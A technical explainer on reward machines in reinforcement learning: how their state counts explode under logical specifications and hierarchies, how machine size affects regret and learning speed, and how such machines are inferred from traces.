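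The formula for this task has a length proportional to *n*². It requires an earlier marker *e* such that, for each *i* from 1 to *n*, the *i*th action after *e* matches the *i*th action after the command. It compares one position at a time, so it doesn't need to list the possible sequences. The *i*th comparison uses *i* nested X operators, so the total number of operators grows as *n*².

The two exponentials arise as follows, if there are two possible actions:

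- There are 2^*n* sequences of *n* actions. An NFA can choose one past sequence, store it and check whether the agent repeats it after the command. This takes on the order of 2^*n* states.
- A DFA has to store the set of all sequences performed so far, since the agent might repeat any of them. There are 2^(2^*n*) such sets. If a sequence belongs to one set but not to another, repeating it after the command earns a reward in only one case, so the two sets need different states.

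| *n* | Possible sequences | Sets of sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 |
| 10 | 1,024 | About 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |

Bansal, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces*, use a similar task, in which a block of *n* bits at the end of the trace must also have appeared before a separator. They show that if every prefix of an infinite trace has to satisfy the formula, even a nondeterministic automaton needs a number of states doubly exponential in *n*. The formula's length *m* is proportional to *n*², so this lower bound is doubly exponential in √*m*, while the general upper bound is doubly exponential in *m*.

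### The same logic looking backwards

Pure-past logic can express the same tasks as LTLf, but translating it to a DFA increases the size by at most a single exponential. Its formulas are evaluated at the latest step and can refer to earlier ones. Y φ means that φ held at the previous step, and φ S ψ means that ψ held at some point and φ has held ever since. A designer can require a coffee request exactly 20 steps before a delivery by writing "delivery and Y...Y request", with 20 Y's. This formula has 23 symbols, while the equivalent reward machine has more than a million states.

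Pure-past formulas cause a smaller increase in size because the truth of each part can be computed from the current step and the previous one. For example, φ S ψ is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and φ S ψ was true at the previous step. A deterministic machine can therefore store one yes-or-no value for each part. Listing the states one by one can take up to 2^*m* entries for *m* parts, but Aminof and colleagues note that the update rules can be produced in time linear in the formula's length.

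In the task of repeating a sequence, a machine that read the trace backwards would need on the order of 2^*n* states. It would start with the sequence that followed the command, so it would only have to store that sequence and look for an earlier match. But a reward machine has to give rewards while the agent acts, so it must read the trace forwards and needs at least 2^(2^*n*) states.

Switching to pure-past logic doesn't shorten the formula for this task. A pure-past formula of length *m* never needs more than about 2^*m* states, so a formula for a task with 2^(2^*n*) states must be at least on the order of 2^*n* long. The LTLf formula's length is on the order of *n*². Aminof and colleagues add that translating from pure-past logic into LTLf can also make a formula exponentially longer, so neither logic is always the shorter one. De Giacomo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Solving MDPs with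 LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives*, cite the same doubly exponential growth for LTLf and singly exponential growth for pure-past logic when applying the logics to decision problems with random outcomes.

### Machines that call other machines

Programmers keep programs short by calling the same function many times. *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to reward machines by letting an edge call another machine. When the called machine reaches its accepting state, the caller moves to the state at the end of the edge. A call stack stores where each caller should resume. No machine may call itself, even indirectly, so every hierarchy has a finite height, which is the largest number of nested calls.

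Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove that every hierarchy has an equivalent flat machine, whose number of states and edges can be exponential in the hierarchy's height. Their proof uses one three-state machine at each height. The bottom machine accepts after the event *a* followed by *b*. Each machine above it has one edge from its start state to a middle state and another from there to its accepting state, and both edges call the machine directly below. Each level therefore doubles the number of times the sequence *a*, *b* must occur, from twice at height 2 to 512 times at height 10, or 1,024 events.

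Flattening replaces each edge with a copy of the called machine. The states at the two ends of the edge serve as the copy's start and accepting states, so if the flat version of the called machine has *U* states, each copy adds *U* − 2. The flat version of the machine above it then has 3 + 2(*U* − 2) = 2*U* − 1 states. Starting from 3, this gives 2^*h* + 1 states at height *h*.

| Height | States in the hierarchy | States in the flat machine |
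|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 12 | 17 |
| 10 | 30 | 1,025 |

Ten machines of three states can thus count to 1,024. The call stack works like a binary number with ten digits, because each machine is in either its first call or its second. (At the bottom, the two options are waiting for *a* and waiting for *b*.)

The theorem is about the number of states that the flattening algorithm produces, and Furelos-Blanco and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller flat machine may exist. No smaller one exists in this example, because each count from 0 to 1,023 needs its own live state.

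The saving depends on reusing machines. If the top machine has ten edges in a row and each calls a different three-state machine, the hierarchy has 11 + 30 = 41 states, while the flat machine has 21.

Calls also do little to shrink the machine when subtasks can be done in any order. In one of the paper's tasks, the agent makes a book from paper and leather, which it can obtain in either order. Separate machines handle the steps for each ingredient, but the top machine still has one branch that starts with paper and another that starts with leather. With *n* ingredients, a top machine built this way would need a state for each possible set of ingredients obtained so far.

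### Merging several rewards into one machine

A designer can also write a reward as a list of formulas, each with its own value. At every step the agent receives the sum of the values of the formulas that the trace so far satisfies. An earlier construction built a DFA for each formula and tracked all their states together, so the numbers of states multiplied. De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues instead merge the automata into a single transducer, a machine that outputs the total reward, and then minimise it. The transducer doesn't record which formula a reward came from, but it never has more states than the earlier construction and sometimes has exponentially fewer.

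Consider a quiz with *n* questions in a fixed order. Each right answer adds 1 to the reward at every step from then on. Separate automata that track which answers were right have 2^*t* possible combined states after *t* answers, and 2^(*n*+1) − 1 in total. But the reward depends only on how many answers were right, so the merged machine needs (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/2 states. For 20 questions, this is 231 states instead of 2,097,151.

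De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues use similar formulas, where the *i*th formula is about the event at step *i*, and report an even larger gap, *n*! against *n*. The factorial overstates the saving because it includes every combination of the automata's states. All the automata count the same steps, so most of those combinations can't occur, and a program that builds only the reachable ones would never create them.

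Merging also lets a designer attach four rewards to one formula without adding states or transitions. The rewards depend on whether the formula is true or false so far, and on whether later events could still change that. Four separate automata could give the same rewards, but their states and transitions would be identical, so one copy with combined rewards is enough.

### How often the worst case occurs

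Theorists designed the doubly exponential examples to be worst cases, and formulas from applications usually produce much smaller automata. *On the Power of Automata Minimization in Reactive Synthesis* (Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier evidence that the doubly exponential growth "does not tend to occur in practice". It also compares the minimal DFA for each formula with the minimal DFA for the same traces read backwards. The upper bound on the backward DFA's size is exponentially smaller, but in practice the backward DFA was often about the same size or larger.

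Experiments in *LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2020) also found little benefit from nondeterminism. The NFA and the minimal DFA had the same number of states for formulas about a moving target, and the NFA was slightly larger for two other families. Every DFA is also an NFA, so the tool didn't find the smallest NFA in those two families. The results also show that the DFAs were not exploding. Umili and colleagues likewise describe the DFA for an LTLf formula as "often quite small in practice".

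In the benchmark used by *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (2023), the environment can ask an agent to increment an *n*-bit binary counter, and the agent tries to get every bit to 1. The minimal DFA for this task grows exponentially with *n*. *Hybrid Compositional Reasoning for Reactive Synthesis from Finite-Horizon Specifications* (2019) also reports that adding bits to a counter guarantees a larger minimal DFA, while joining more randomly chosen formulas together does not.

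*Forward LTLf Synthesis* (2023) describes a benchmark game in which the environment increases one *n*-bit counter and the agent has to catch up with another. The two counters have up to 4^*n* pairs of values, compared with 2^*n* values for one counter.

These counter games grow exponentially, not doubly exponentially. An *n*-bit counter has 2^*n* values, but a formula can describe it with a rule for each bit. The 2023 best-effort experiments used at most 10 bits (1,024 values), while the 2019 experiments used up to 20 (about a million).

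The reassuring results may also depend on which formulas researchers tested. Many of the benchmarks join small standard formulas together, and the measurements exclude any automaton that was too large for the tool to build. Large counts are common in regular expressions written for real software. Holík and colleagues found that some matching tools failed on large repetition limits while still building the NFA, before the subset construction could cause further exponential growth.

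The length of a formula is therefore a poor guide to the size of its machine. A designer learns more by checking how high the machine has to count and whether several counts can run at once.

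## Does a larger machine make the agent learn more slowly?

If the agent has the whole reward machine from the start, it only needs to learn how to act. It must choose an action for every pair of environment state and machine state, so a machine with a million states gives it a million times as many choices as a one-state machine. A standard algorithm may lose about a thousand times as much reward while it learns. An algorithm that uses the machine's transition table can avoid almost all of this extra loss, but it must still compute and store a million times as many values.

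### What a standard algorithm may lose

Theorists often measure the speed of learning by regret, the reward that an agent loses by not following the best policy from the start. In each episode, the loss is the expected total reward of the best policy minus that of the policy the agent used, and regret is the sum of these losses. Lin and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*, express it in terms of five quantities:

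- *O*, the number of environment states, such as the courier's squares
- *A*, the number of actions
- *H*, the number of steps in an episode
- *T*, the total number of steps over all episodes
- *Q*, the number of machine states.

The product state space has *QO* states. An algorithm that ignores how these states are related cannot guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √(*HQOAT*).

A rough calculation explains the square root. If the agent spreads its *T* steps evenly over the *QOA* pairs of product state and action, it tries each pair *T*/(*QOA*) times. The error in an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tries, so the agent loses about √(*QOA*/*T*) of reward per step, or √(*QOAT*) over *T* steps. The extra factor of √*H* arises because one mistake can affect the rewards for the rest of the episode.

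For the task of visiting 20 rooms in any order, *Q* is 2²⁰ and √*Q* is 1,024. The effect on training time is larger, because the agent needs a number of steps proportional to *Q* to bring the loss per step down to a given level. It therefore needs about a million times as many steps as when *Q* is 1.

This guarantee has to cover the worst possible task with *QO* states, but the product of an environment and a reward machine is a special kind of task. In *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues (2024) note that the standard worst-case examples for tasks that never end cannot be products of this kind. A standard algorithm may therefore do better with a reward machine than its guarantee suggests.

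### Learning the environment once for all machine states

An agent that knows the machine has to learn only how the environment behaves. In the product, the probability of moving from (*q*, *o*) to (*q′*, *o′*) is *p*(*o′* | *o*, *a*), which is unknown, times τ(*q′* | *q*, *L*(*o*, *a*, *o′*)), which the agent can look up. For an ordinary reward machine, τ is always 0 or 1. Lin and Zhang also allow machines with random transitions, as long as the agent knows the probabilities.

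Lin and Zhang's algorithm estimates *p* by counting how often each action leads from one environment state to another, and it pools the counts from all machine states. Suppose the courier tries to go north from a certain square 100 times and slips sideways ten times. A standard algorithm keeps a separate count for each set of rooms the courier could have visited by then, so it has no data for most of the 1,048,576 sets. Their algorithm uses all 100 attempts for every set.

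The agent also needs to know how far its value estimates might be wrong. Let *V*(*q′*, *o′*) be the value of a product state at the next step. Lin and Zhang define

*W*(*q*, *o*, *a*, *o′*) = Σ τ(*q′* | *q*, *L*(*o*, *a*, *o′*)) *V*(*q′*, *o′*), summed over *q′*.

This is the value of landing on *o′*, averaged over the machine's next state. For an ordinary reward machine, it is the value of *o′* paired with the one machine state that the table gives. If *P̂* and *p̂* are the agent's estimates of the transition probabilities in the product and in the environment, then the error in the expected next value is

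Σ (*P̂* − *P*) *V* = Σ (*p̂*(*o′* | *o*, *a*) − *p*(*o′* | *o*, *a*)) *W*(*q*, *o*, *a*, *o′*).

The left side has a term for every product state and the right side has one for each of the *O* environment states. The only unknown on the right is *p*, and the error in its estimate depends on how often the agent has tried *a* in *o*, regardless of the machine's state. The algorithm adds a bonus to the value of actions the agent has seldom tried, to encourage exploration. Each try of *a* in *o* now shrinks the bonus for all machine states at once. The agent therefore spreads its steps over *OA* pairs instead of *QOA*, and the rough calculation gives √(*OAT*).

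The exact theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − ρ, the regret is at most

72ι√(*HOAT*) + 2500*H*²*O*²*A*^(3/2)ι² + 4*H*√(*T*ι), where ι = ln(6*QOAT*/ρ).

*Q* appears only inside the logarithm. It is there because the agent has a separate *W* for every machine state, and its estimates must be accurate for all of them at once. The more estimates there are, the wider the margin of error each one needs, but the margin grows very slowly. Raising *Q* from 1 to 2²⁰ adds ln(2²⁰), about 14, to ι.

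ι multiplies the first term, so the percentage increase depends on the other quantities. With 100 squares, four actions, 50-step episodes, two trillion steps and ρ = 0.05, ι rises from 39 to 53. This increases the first term by about 35%, while √*Q* grows by a factor of 1,024.

The first term determines the growth of regret once *T* ≥ *H*³*O*³*A*² and *OA* ≥ *H*. In this example, the first condition requires two trillion steps. Even then, the middle term alone is about 1.4 × 10¹⁵, more than the agent could lose in that many steps if it earned nothing. The middle term still exceeds that maximum loss with a single machine state. The theorem describes how regret grows with *Q*, but its constants are far too large to predict how long a particular courier would take to train. It also requires a tabular setting, in which the agent can keep a separate count for each environment state and action.

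Lin and Zhang tested their algorithm in two environments, averaging each result over 16 runs. In the first, a warehouse robot had to pick up an item and deliver it, with a 20% chance that the item wasn't ready and a 10% chance that the delivery point was busy. The algorithm had lower regret than a standard one run on the product on grids of 3 × 3, 4 × 4 and 5 × 5, and the gap widened with larger grids and longer episodes. In the second, a swimmer had to visit both ends of a river in turn. The algorithm did little better than two earlier ones by Bourel and colleagues when the river had five positions, but clearly better when it had 15. The experiments made the environments larger but kept the tasks the same, so they didn't test how regret depends on *Q*, and the evidence for the logarithm comes from the proof.

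A second theorem in the paper gives a data requirement that does not depend on *Q*. The agent first explores without any rewards, for a number of episodes that grows roughly as *O*⁵*A*³*H*²*G*²/ε², where *G* is the largest possible total reward and ε is the shortfall the designer will accept. It can then use the same data for any reward that depends on the past, provided a planner can compute a good policy from the estimated environment. Such a planner exists for a reward machine of any size, because standard planning methods can solve the product exactly.

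### Computing and storing the policy

The planner's work still grows with *Q*. Lin and Zhang's algorithm loops over every machine state, square, action and step of the episode. With 2²⁰ machine states and the same grid and episodes as before, it computes about 21 billion values each time it plans, and computing each one requires a sum over the possible next squares. The basic algorithm does this before every episode. Bourel and colleagues' algorithm keeps its policy until it has doubled the number of times it has tried some pair, and Lin and Zhang used a similar shortcut in their experiments. This makes planning less frequent but doesn't reduce the work each time.

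For 20 rooms, counterfactual Q-learning makes 1,048,576 updates at every step, one per live machine state, even though it does no planning. A million steps in the environment therefore lead to about a trillion updates of a table with 419 million entries. The extra computing may be worthwhile for a physical robot that takes a second per step, but in a simulator that runs thousands of steps a second, the updates would take up nearly all the time.

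The agent can skip some counterfactual updates. *About Time* (2025) uses reward machines with clocks that can each have many values, and restricts counterfactual updates to clock values within a fixed distance of the real one, typically less than 5. Tabular Q-learning can still converge when counterfactual updates are left out, because the updates from real steps are enough in the long run, but the agent learns less from each step.

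### When a step doesn't apply to every machine state

Pooling and counterfactual updates both assume that the environment behaves the same way in every machine state. If a courier with 30 parcels slips more often than one with two, a step taken with two parcels is a misleading sample for a courier with 30. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) deals with environments whose transition probabilities change when the task enters a new phase. If its agent makes counterfactual updates, it updates only the machine states in the current phase. When the agent misjudges the phase, it updates all the states of the wrong phase with a misleading sample, so one error affects many table entries.

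The assumption also fails if completed subtasks disappear from the environment. Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks*, give the example of an agent that collects boxes from a grid. Once the agent has taken box 1, stepping on that box's square no longer produces the event "box 1". A counterfactual update for a machine state in which box 1 is still uncollected would teach the agent that the square is useless. They conclude that the agent can update only the machine states that it could still reach from the current one.

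This restriction removes most of the updates as the task progresses. Suppose there are 20 boxes and the agent can carry them all. Once it has collected *k* boxes, only the 2^(20−*k*) states that include those *k* boxes remain valid. The agent can update all 1,048,576 states at the start but only 1,024 after it has collected 10 boxes.

A designer could restore the assumption by including the boxes in the environment's state, but this multiplies *O* by up to 2²⁰. The bound of √(*HOAT*) then grows by up to 1,024, the same factor that the known machine had removed. To avoid this, the agent would need to know in advance how collecting a box changes the grid. The courier's hatches and rooms don't cause this problem because they look and behave the same after every visit.

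### Long tasks and large machines

An agent can take much longer to learn with one machine than with another of the same size. An order for 999,999 parcels and a tour of 20 rooms both need about a million live states, but the courier needs at least a million steps to fill the order once, while the tour might take 50. The number of steps per episode, *H*, appears outside the logarithm in the regret bound, so the guarantee is much worse for the parcel order. A shorter notation for the count would not shorten the episode, because the courier would still have to visit the hatch 999,999 times.

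The same distinction matters in tasks that never end, where there is no *H*. Bourel and colleagues measure the length of such a task by the diameter of the product, *D*×. This is the expected number of steps from one product state to another under the best policy for reaching it, taken for the pair of states for which this number is largest.

They illustrate it with a machine whose *Q* states form a cycle. At each step, the agent has probability δ of reaching a position from which it can move the machine one place in either direction. Each move therefore takes about 1/δ steps, and travelling halfway round takes *Q*/2 moves. For δ = 0.1, the diameter is about 501 steps with 100 machine states and 5,001 with 1,000.

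Bourel and colleagues prove that in some tasks every algorithm has a regret of at least order √(*D*×*OAT*), even if it knows the machine and its rewards. *Q* doesn't appear in this formula, but the tasks in the proof have a diameter of at least 6*Q*. Regret in these tasks therefore grows at least as fast as √*Q*, and knowing the machine can't make that growth logarithmic. With episodes, no trip can take more than *H* steps, because the agent then starts again.

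Many large machines have a small diameter. If a visit to the depot clears the courier's record and the task then continues, the courier can get from any set of visited rooms to any other in at most 21 trips, by going to the depot and then to the rooms it needs. Getting from an empty record to 999,999 parcels takes 999,999 visits to the hatch. The square root of the diameter is therefore roughly 200 times as large for the count, assuming trips in the two tasks are about equally long.

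For known deterministic machines, Bourel and colleagues' upper bound partly replaces the full diameter with a smaller one, which covers only trips between machine states that the agent could enter in its next step. In the cycle with δ = 0.1, this smaller diameter is at most about 21 steps, however large *Q* is. The full diameter remains in a second term that doesn't grow with *O* or *A*. If the machine's transitions are random and the agent must also learn their probabilities, *Q* appears directly in the bound.

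### One machine for every count, or one for each

Experiments that compare notations often change something else too. Bester and colleagues tested an agent that had to see the letter A *N* times, then B, then C, and then D *N* times. Over 40 trials, they measured how many environment steps the agent took before it could solve the task. One counting automaton covered every *N*, so the agent using it trained once. The agents with reward machines had a separate machine for each *N* and learned a new policy each time. The agent with the counting automaton needed far fewer steps in total.

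This result largely measures reuse. A single reward machine could also cover every *N* up to a limit *M*. It would need *M* + 1 states while the agent counts the A's, *M* after B and *M* after C, for a total of 3*M* + 1 live states, or 31 when *M* = 10. Each of its states corresponds to one configuration of the counting automaton, so a tabular agent that made the same counterfactual updates would learn equally fast with either. In this task, the agent would probably have needed fewer steps with one larger reward machine than with the collection of small ones.

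In the same paper's office task with mail and coffee, the counting automaton led to faster learning in all cases, averaged over five trials. The number of states can't explain this gap by itself, because a table for the counting automaton needs entries for the same combinations of state and counter values as the unrolled reward machine. The two programs may have differed in which updates they made. In a task with exactly one item of mail and no counting, the two methods performed about equally over ten trials. Bester and colleagues explain that the methods are equivalent for such tasks.

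Donnelly and colleagues later used the letter environment to test their own notation, which can also count. Their agents learned faster than plain Q-learning with a counting automaton but more slowly than counterfactual Q-learning with one. The two learners with the counting automaton had the same memory, so the counterfactual updates explain their difference in speed.

### Subgoals and hierarchies

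Furelos-Blanco and colleagues compared hierarchies of reward machines with equivalent flat ones in CraftWorld, a grid where the agent gathers materials and makes things from them. They wrote the hierarchies by hand and used the smallest possible flat machines, so the flat versions had no unnecessary states. The grid was 13 × 13 and divided into four rooms with lava in each. Each of the five runs used a different set of ten random layouts.

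One agent used the hierarchy and learned a separate policy for each call to another machine. Two others used the flat machine, one with the same method without the calls and the other with counterfactual updates. All three learned at a similar rate in the simplest task, filling a bucket with milk, whose flat machine has only four states. The agent with the hierarchy learned faster in the two longer tasks, which were making a book and a quill, and making a cake.

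Furelos-Blanco and colleagues attribute this to sparse rewards. In the flat machine with counterfactual updates, the agent receives a reward only when it finishes the whole task. Each call in the hierarchy has its own goal, such as making paper, which the agent can learn to achieve without first completing the rest of the task. The hierarchy's advantage was limited in small grids and in environments without lava, where the agent could reach the goal whatever subtasks it chose. The hierarchy therefore seems to help mainly by supplying subgoals, and a large flat machine with well-chosen intermediate rewards might provide some of the same benefit.

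Learning subtasks separately can also produce a worse final policy. In an example from Toro Icarte and colleagues, an agent has to fetch coffee and take it to an office. If it learns to reach coffee as quickly as possible, it will go to the nearest coffee machine, even when another one would make the whole trip shorter.

Levina and colleagues apply a similar idea to subtasks that can be done in any order, and still guarantee an optimal policy in tabular settings. In their delivery task, the agent carries boxes to a station one at a time. It learns one policy for reaching each box and one for reaching the station, so 20 boxes need 21 policies, however many sets of boxes could remain. A separate part of the algorithm chooses the next box using an estimate of the steps left to the goal. In four domains, some with continuous movement, the method scaled better than the existing algorithms it was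 tested against.

The state explosion remains in the part that chooses the order. As defined, this part has a state for each pair of a remaining set of boxes and a box in that set, which gives at least *N* × 2^(*N*−1) states, or about ten million for 20 boxes. But the agent stores only one number for each of these states, whereas a flat machine needs a value for every square and action in each of its states.

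Levina and colleagues also write that an agent with the flat machine must explore up to *N*! orders to find the best one. This overstates the difficulty. The best way to finish depends on where the agent is and which boxes remain, not on the order in which it collected the others. An agent that learns values for the product can therefore reuse what it learns about a set of collected boxes for every order that produces that set. With 20 boxes, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders but only about a million sets.

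### Neural networks

In most large environments, the agent can't keep a table of values, so it estimates them with a neural network. The regret bounds then no longer apply, and Q-learning is no longer guaranteed to converge. The 2018 method learns a separate value function for each machine state, so a machine with a million states would need a million networks. Toro Icarte and colleagues' later version uses one network that takes the machine state as an input, and it performed slightly better in their experiments.

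Counterfactual experiences still take memory and computation. The agent stores them in a replay buffer, a memory of past steps from which it draws training examples. Bester and colleagues used a buffer that held 50,000 experiences and drew 32 examples per machine state for each training update. If the machine had 2²⁰ states, one step would produce enough experiences to fill this buffer about 20 times, and each update would require about 33.5 million examples. A designer would have to use only a sample of the machine states.

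The network's learning speed also depends on how the programmer encodes the machine's state. The programmer could give each state a separate input. With 2²⁰ states and a first layer of 128 neurons, like the one Bester and colleagues used, this requires 134 million weights, and training on one set of visited rooms doesn't change the input weights for any other set. Alternatively, the programmer could use 20 inputs, one for whether the courier has visited each room, which need only 2,560 weights. What the network learns about avoiding a visited room can then carry over to sets it hasn't trained on.

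The number of machine states is the same under both encodings. A programmer who unrolls a counter can still keep the numbers, by giving the flat machine's states names such as "7 parcels" that a program converts back into inputs. A count given as a single number may have the opposite problem, because the network has to treat nearly identical inputs differently. At the depot, 999,998 and 999,999 parcels require opposite actions. An extra input that shows whether the order is complete would make the distinction easier to learn.

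*ARM-FM* (2025) uses AI models to write reward machines from descriptions in ordinary language. It also uses a richer encoding of the machine state. The policy receives a language embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the current state's description. States with similar descriptions get similar inputs, so the agent can reuse skills between them.

Other researchers encode the whole automaton so that one policy can follow many tasks. *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a network that treats the automaton as a graph and passes information along its edges. The training automata had at most ten states. In tests that included other types of automata, the network gave every sampled automaton a different embedding. Policies also learned better with these embeddings than with those from an earlier method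 that had no correctness guarantee.

These results don't show that the method would work for an exploded machine. For an automaton with *n* states, the network makes *n* rounds of updates, and each round covers every state, so a machine with 2²⁰ states would need about a trillion updates to encode once. *Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2024) offers a way to avoid this for tasks that combine several conditions. Its network takes the separate automata for the conditions as input and doesn't need their product. The task of visiting 20 rooms could be given as 20 two-state automata, with 40 states in total instead of about a million.

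## Can a machine with many states be inferred from traces?

So far the agent has had the reward machine from the start. If nobody has written one, a program can try to infer it from traces of past episodes. Existing programs can often infer machines with three to six states, but several have timed out on machines with seven to nine. With a larger machine, the program has more candidates to search and needs more traces to tell them apart.

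### Finding the smallest machine that fits

Many machines fit any given set of traces. At one extreme, a machine with a separate state for every history in the data would reproduce the traces exactly but predict nothing about new ones. Most methods therefore look for the smallest machine that gives the right reward on every trace, in the hope that it will also be right about new traces.

Suppose the courier earns a reward of 1 for bringing at least five parcels to the depot, and arriving with fewer ends the episode with no reward. The program has four traces. In three of them, the courier arrived with zero, one and two parcels respectively and earned nothing. In the fourth, it arrived with five and earned 1.

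Furelos-Blanco and colleagues begin their search with three states: a start state, an accepting state and a rejecting state. If no machine of that size fits the traces, their program adds a state and tries again. On the courier's traces, a search like this would fail with three, four and five states and succeed with six, of which four are live. The states after zero, one and two parcels must all give no reward at the depot. If any two of them were the same state, further parcels would only take the machine round a loop of states that give no reward, and it could never give one after five parcels. The machine therefore needs three live states that give no reward at the depot and one that does.

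The correct machine has six live states, but the two smallest machines that fit the traces have fewer, so both are wrong. Both give the reward after three parcels. In one, further parcels change nothing, so the threshold is three. In the other, a fourth parcel returns the machine to the state for two parcels, so it gives the reward after three, five and seven parcels but not after four or six.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues let the agent act while the program is still inferring the machine. When an episode contradicts the current machine, the program adds the episode's trace to its examples and searches again. A courier with either of the wrong machines would take three parcels to the depot and earn nothing, which rules out both machines. The next machine would have a threshold of four, and one more failure would correct it to five.

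### A search that grows faster than the machine

E. Mark Gold proved in 1978 that finding the smallest automaton consistent with a set of examples is NP-hard. Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth later proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an automaton whose size is within a fixed power of the smallest one's. Both results apply to reward machines because a reward machine can reward exactly the traces that an automaton accepts.

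Inference is difficult because the traces have gaps. If they showed every possible future after every history, the program could create one state for each class of equivalent histories. Because of the gaps, it has to choose which histories to merge, as a designer does when the environment rules out some futures.

These are worst-case results, and a good solver can still succeed on many small problems. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues use ILASP, a system for inductive logic programming. It takes a list of candidate rules and looks for a selection of them that explains all the examples. Ardon and colleagues give the number of candidate rules for the conditions on a machine's edges:

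(|*U*| − 2)(|*U*| − 1) · *k* · 2|*P*|

Here |*U*| is the number of states, including one accepting and one rejecting state, and |*P*| is the number of events. An edge can start in any state except those two and end in any state except the one it starts in. Up to *k* edges can join the same two states, which allows alternatives such as "checkpoint 4 or checkpoint 5". For each possible edge and event, one rule requires the event and one forbids it.

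A satisfiability solver, which looks for true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions, can also search for a machine. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) uses one variable for each combination of a state, a label and a possible next state, so a machine with |*U*| states and *m* labels needs |*U*|²*m* variables. The conditions require that each state and label have exactly one next state and that certain pairs of histories end in different states.

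The table below applies both formulas to the task of visiting *n* rooms in any order before going to the depot. The machine has 2^*n* + 2 states and *n* + 1 events. The figures assume that *k* = 1, that only one event can occur at a time, and that steps without an event leave the state unchanged.

| Rooms | States | Candidate rules in ILASP | Variables for a satisfiability solver |
|---|---|---|---|
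| 2 | 6 | 120 | 108 |
| 4 | 18 | 2,720 | 1,620 |
| 6 | 66 | 58,240 | 30,492 |
| 10 | 1,026 | 23,091,200 | 11,579,436 |

Each extra room multiplies both counts by roughly four to five. If events could occur together, the solver would need variables for every subset of events, which comes to about 2.2 billion variables for ten rooms.

Even 120 rules allow 2¹²⁰ possible selections, about 10³⁶. Solvers can discard huge groups of these at once, so the counts don't directly predict running times. But a search that starts with three states also has to prove that every smaller machine fails, which for six rooms means 63 failed searches before the one that succeeds.

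State names add further work because the same machine can appear under different namings. When Shehab and colleagues used their solver to find every machine that fitted a four-room patrol, it returned six copies of the same four-state machine, because the start state was fixed and the other three could be named in 3! = 6 ways. A machine with 64 live states would have 63! copies, about 2 × 10⁸⁷, unless the programmer adds conditions that fix the names.

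Traces can make the inference problem large even when the machine is small. The patrol machine needs only 64 variables, but histories of up to six steps produced 168,341 pairs that had to end in different states. Shehab and colleagues then assumed that repeating the same label never changes the state, which is true of the patrol. The assumption reduced the number of pairs to 7,264 and the solver's time from 6.97 seconds to 0.81.

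### Merging states instead of searching

State merging avoids searching through every machine of a given size. The program first builds a tree with one state for each distinct history in the traces, then merges states as long as the result still gives the right rewards. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) adapts a state-merging method from 1992. Its program works outwards from the start state and tries to merge each new state with one it has already kept. Merging two states forces it to merge the states that follow them on the same label, and this repeats down the tree. If this leads to a contradiction, the program tries another merge. If every merge fails, it keeps the new state.

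On the courier's four traces, the tree has a live state for each count of parcels from zero to five. States 1, 2 and 3 fail every merge, so the program keeps them. It can't merge state 4 with state 0 or 1, because state 5 would then have to merge with state 1 or 2, where the depot pays nothing. It can merge state 4 with state 2, because state 5 then merges with state 3, and no trace shows what the depot pays after three parcels. If the program tries the kept states in order, it returns the machine that pays after three, five and seven parcels.

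The method is fast because it never undoes a merge. Let *T* be the number of states in the tree and *F* the largest number of recorded outputs at any state. Wu and colleagues show that the running time is at most proportional to *T*³*F*. If the traces visit every state, use every transition and contain evidence against every wrong merge, the bound becomes |*U*|*mTF* and the program finds the smallest correct machine. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because in practice the program needs only enough evidence to avoid the wrong merges it considers.

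Wu and colleagues used tasks with three, four and five phases to compare their program with one based on hidden Markov models and another based on integer linear programming.

| Grid | Phases | State merging | Hidden Markov model | Integer programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 3 | 1.3 s | 104.0 s | 5.3 s |
| 4 × 4 | 4 | 3.9 s | Over 6,000 s | About 5,500 s |
| 5 × 5 | 5 | 56.1 s | Timed out | Timed out |

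The integer programming method took about a thousand times as long with four phases as with three. State merging was much faster but took 14 times as long with five phases as with four. The grid grew with the number of phases, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the increase came from the machine's size.

In a further test on a 25 × 25 grid, the program inferred two machines, one that predicts rewards and one that predicts the agent's next observation. The second machine is useful because the smallest reward machine may leave out facts that the agent needs. In one of the paper's examples, the reward depends only on whether the agent has visited a certain room, but the agent also has to remember whether it has the key to that room. The machines had two and seven states. Inferring them took 412 seconds from 1,000 traces and 4,175 seconds from 10,000.

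In the same test, when Wu and colleagues withheld the second machine's state from the program during inference, the reward machine grew to 15 states with 10,000 traces and to 218 with 1,000. Unlike an exhaustive search for the smallest machine, state merging can return a larger machine when it has less data, probably because an early wrong merge conflicts with later evidence and forces the program to keep extra states.

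### Asking for the missing traces

A program that can choose its own traces can fill the gaps. Dana Angluin's algorithm L*, published in 1987, uses two kinds of query. The first returns the reward that follows a given sequence of labels. The second tests whether a proposed machine is correct and, if it isn't, returns a trace on which it fails. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of states in the smallest correct machine, the number of labels and the length of the longest trace returned.

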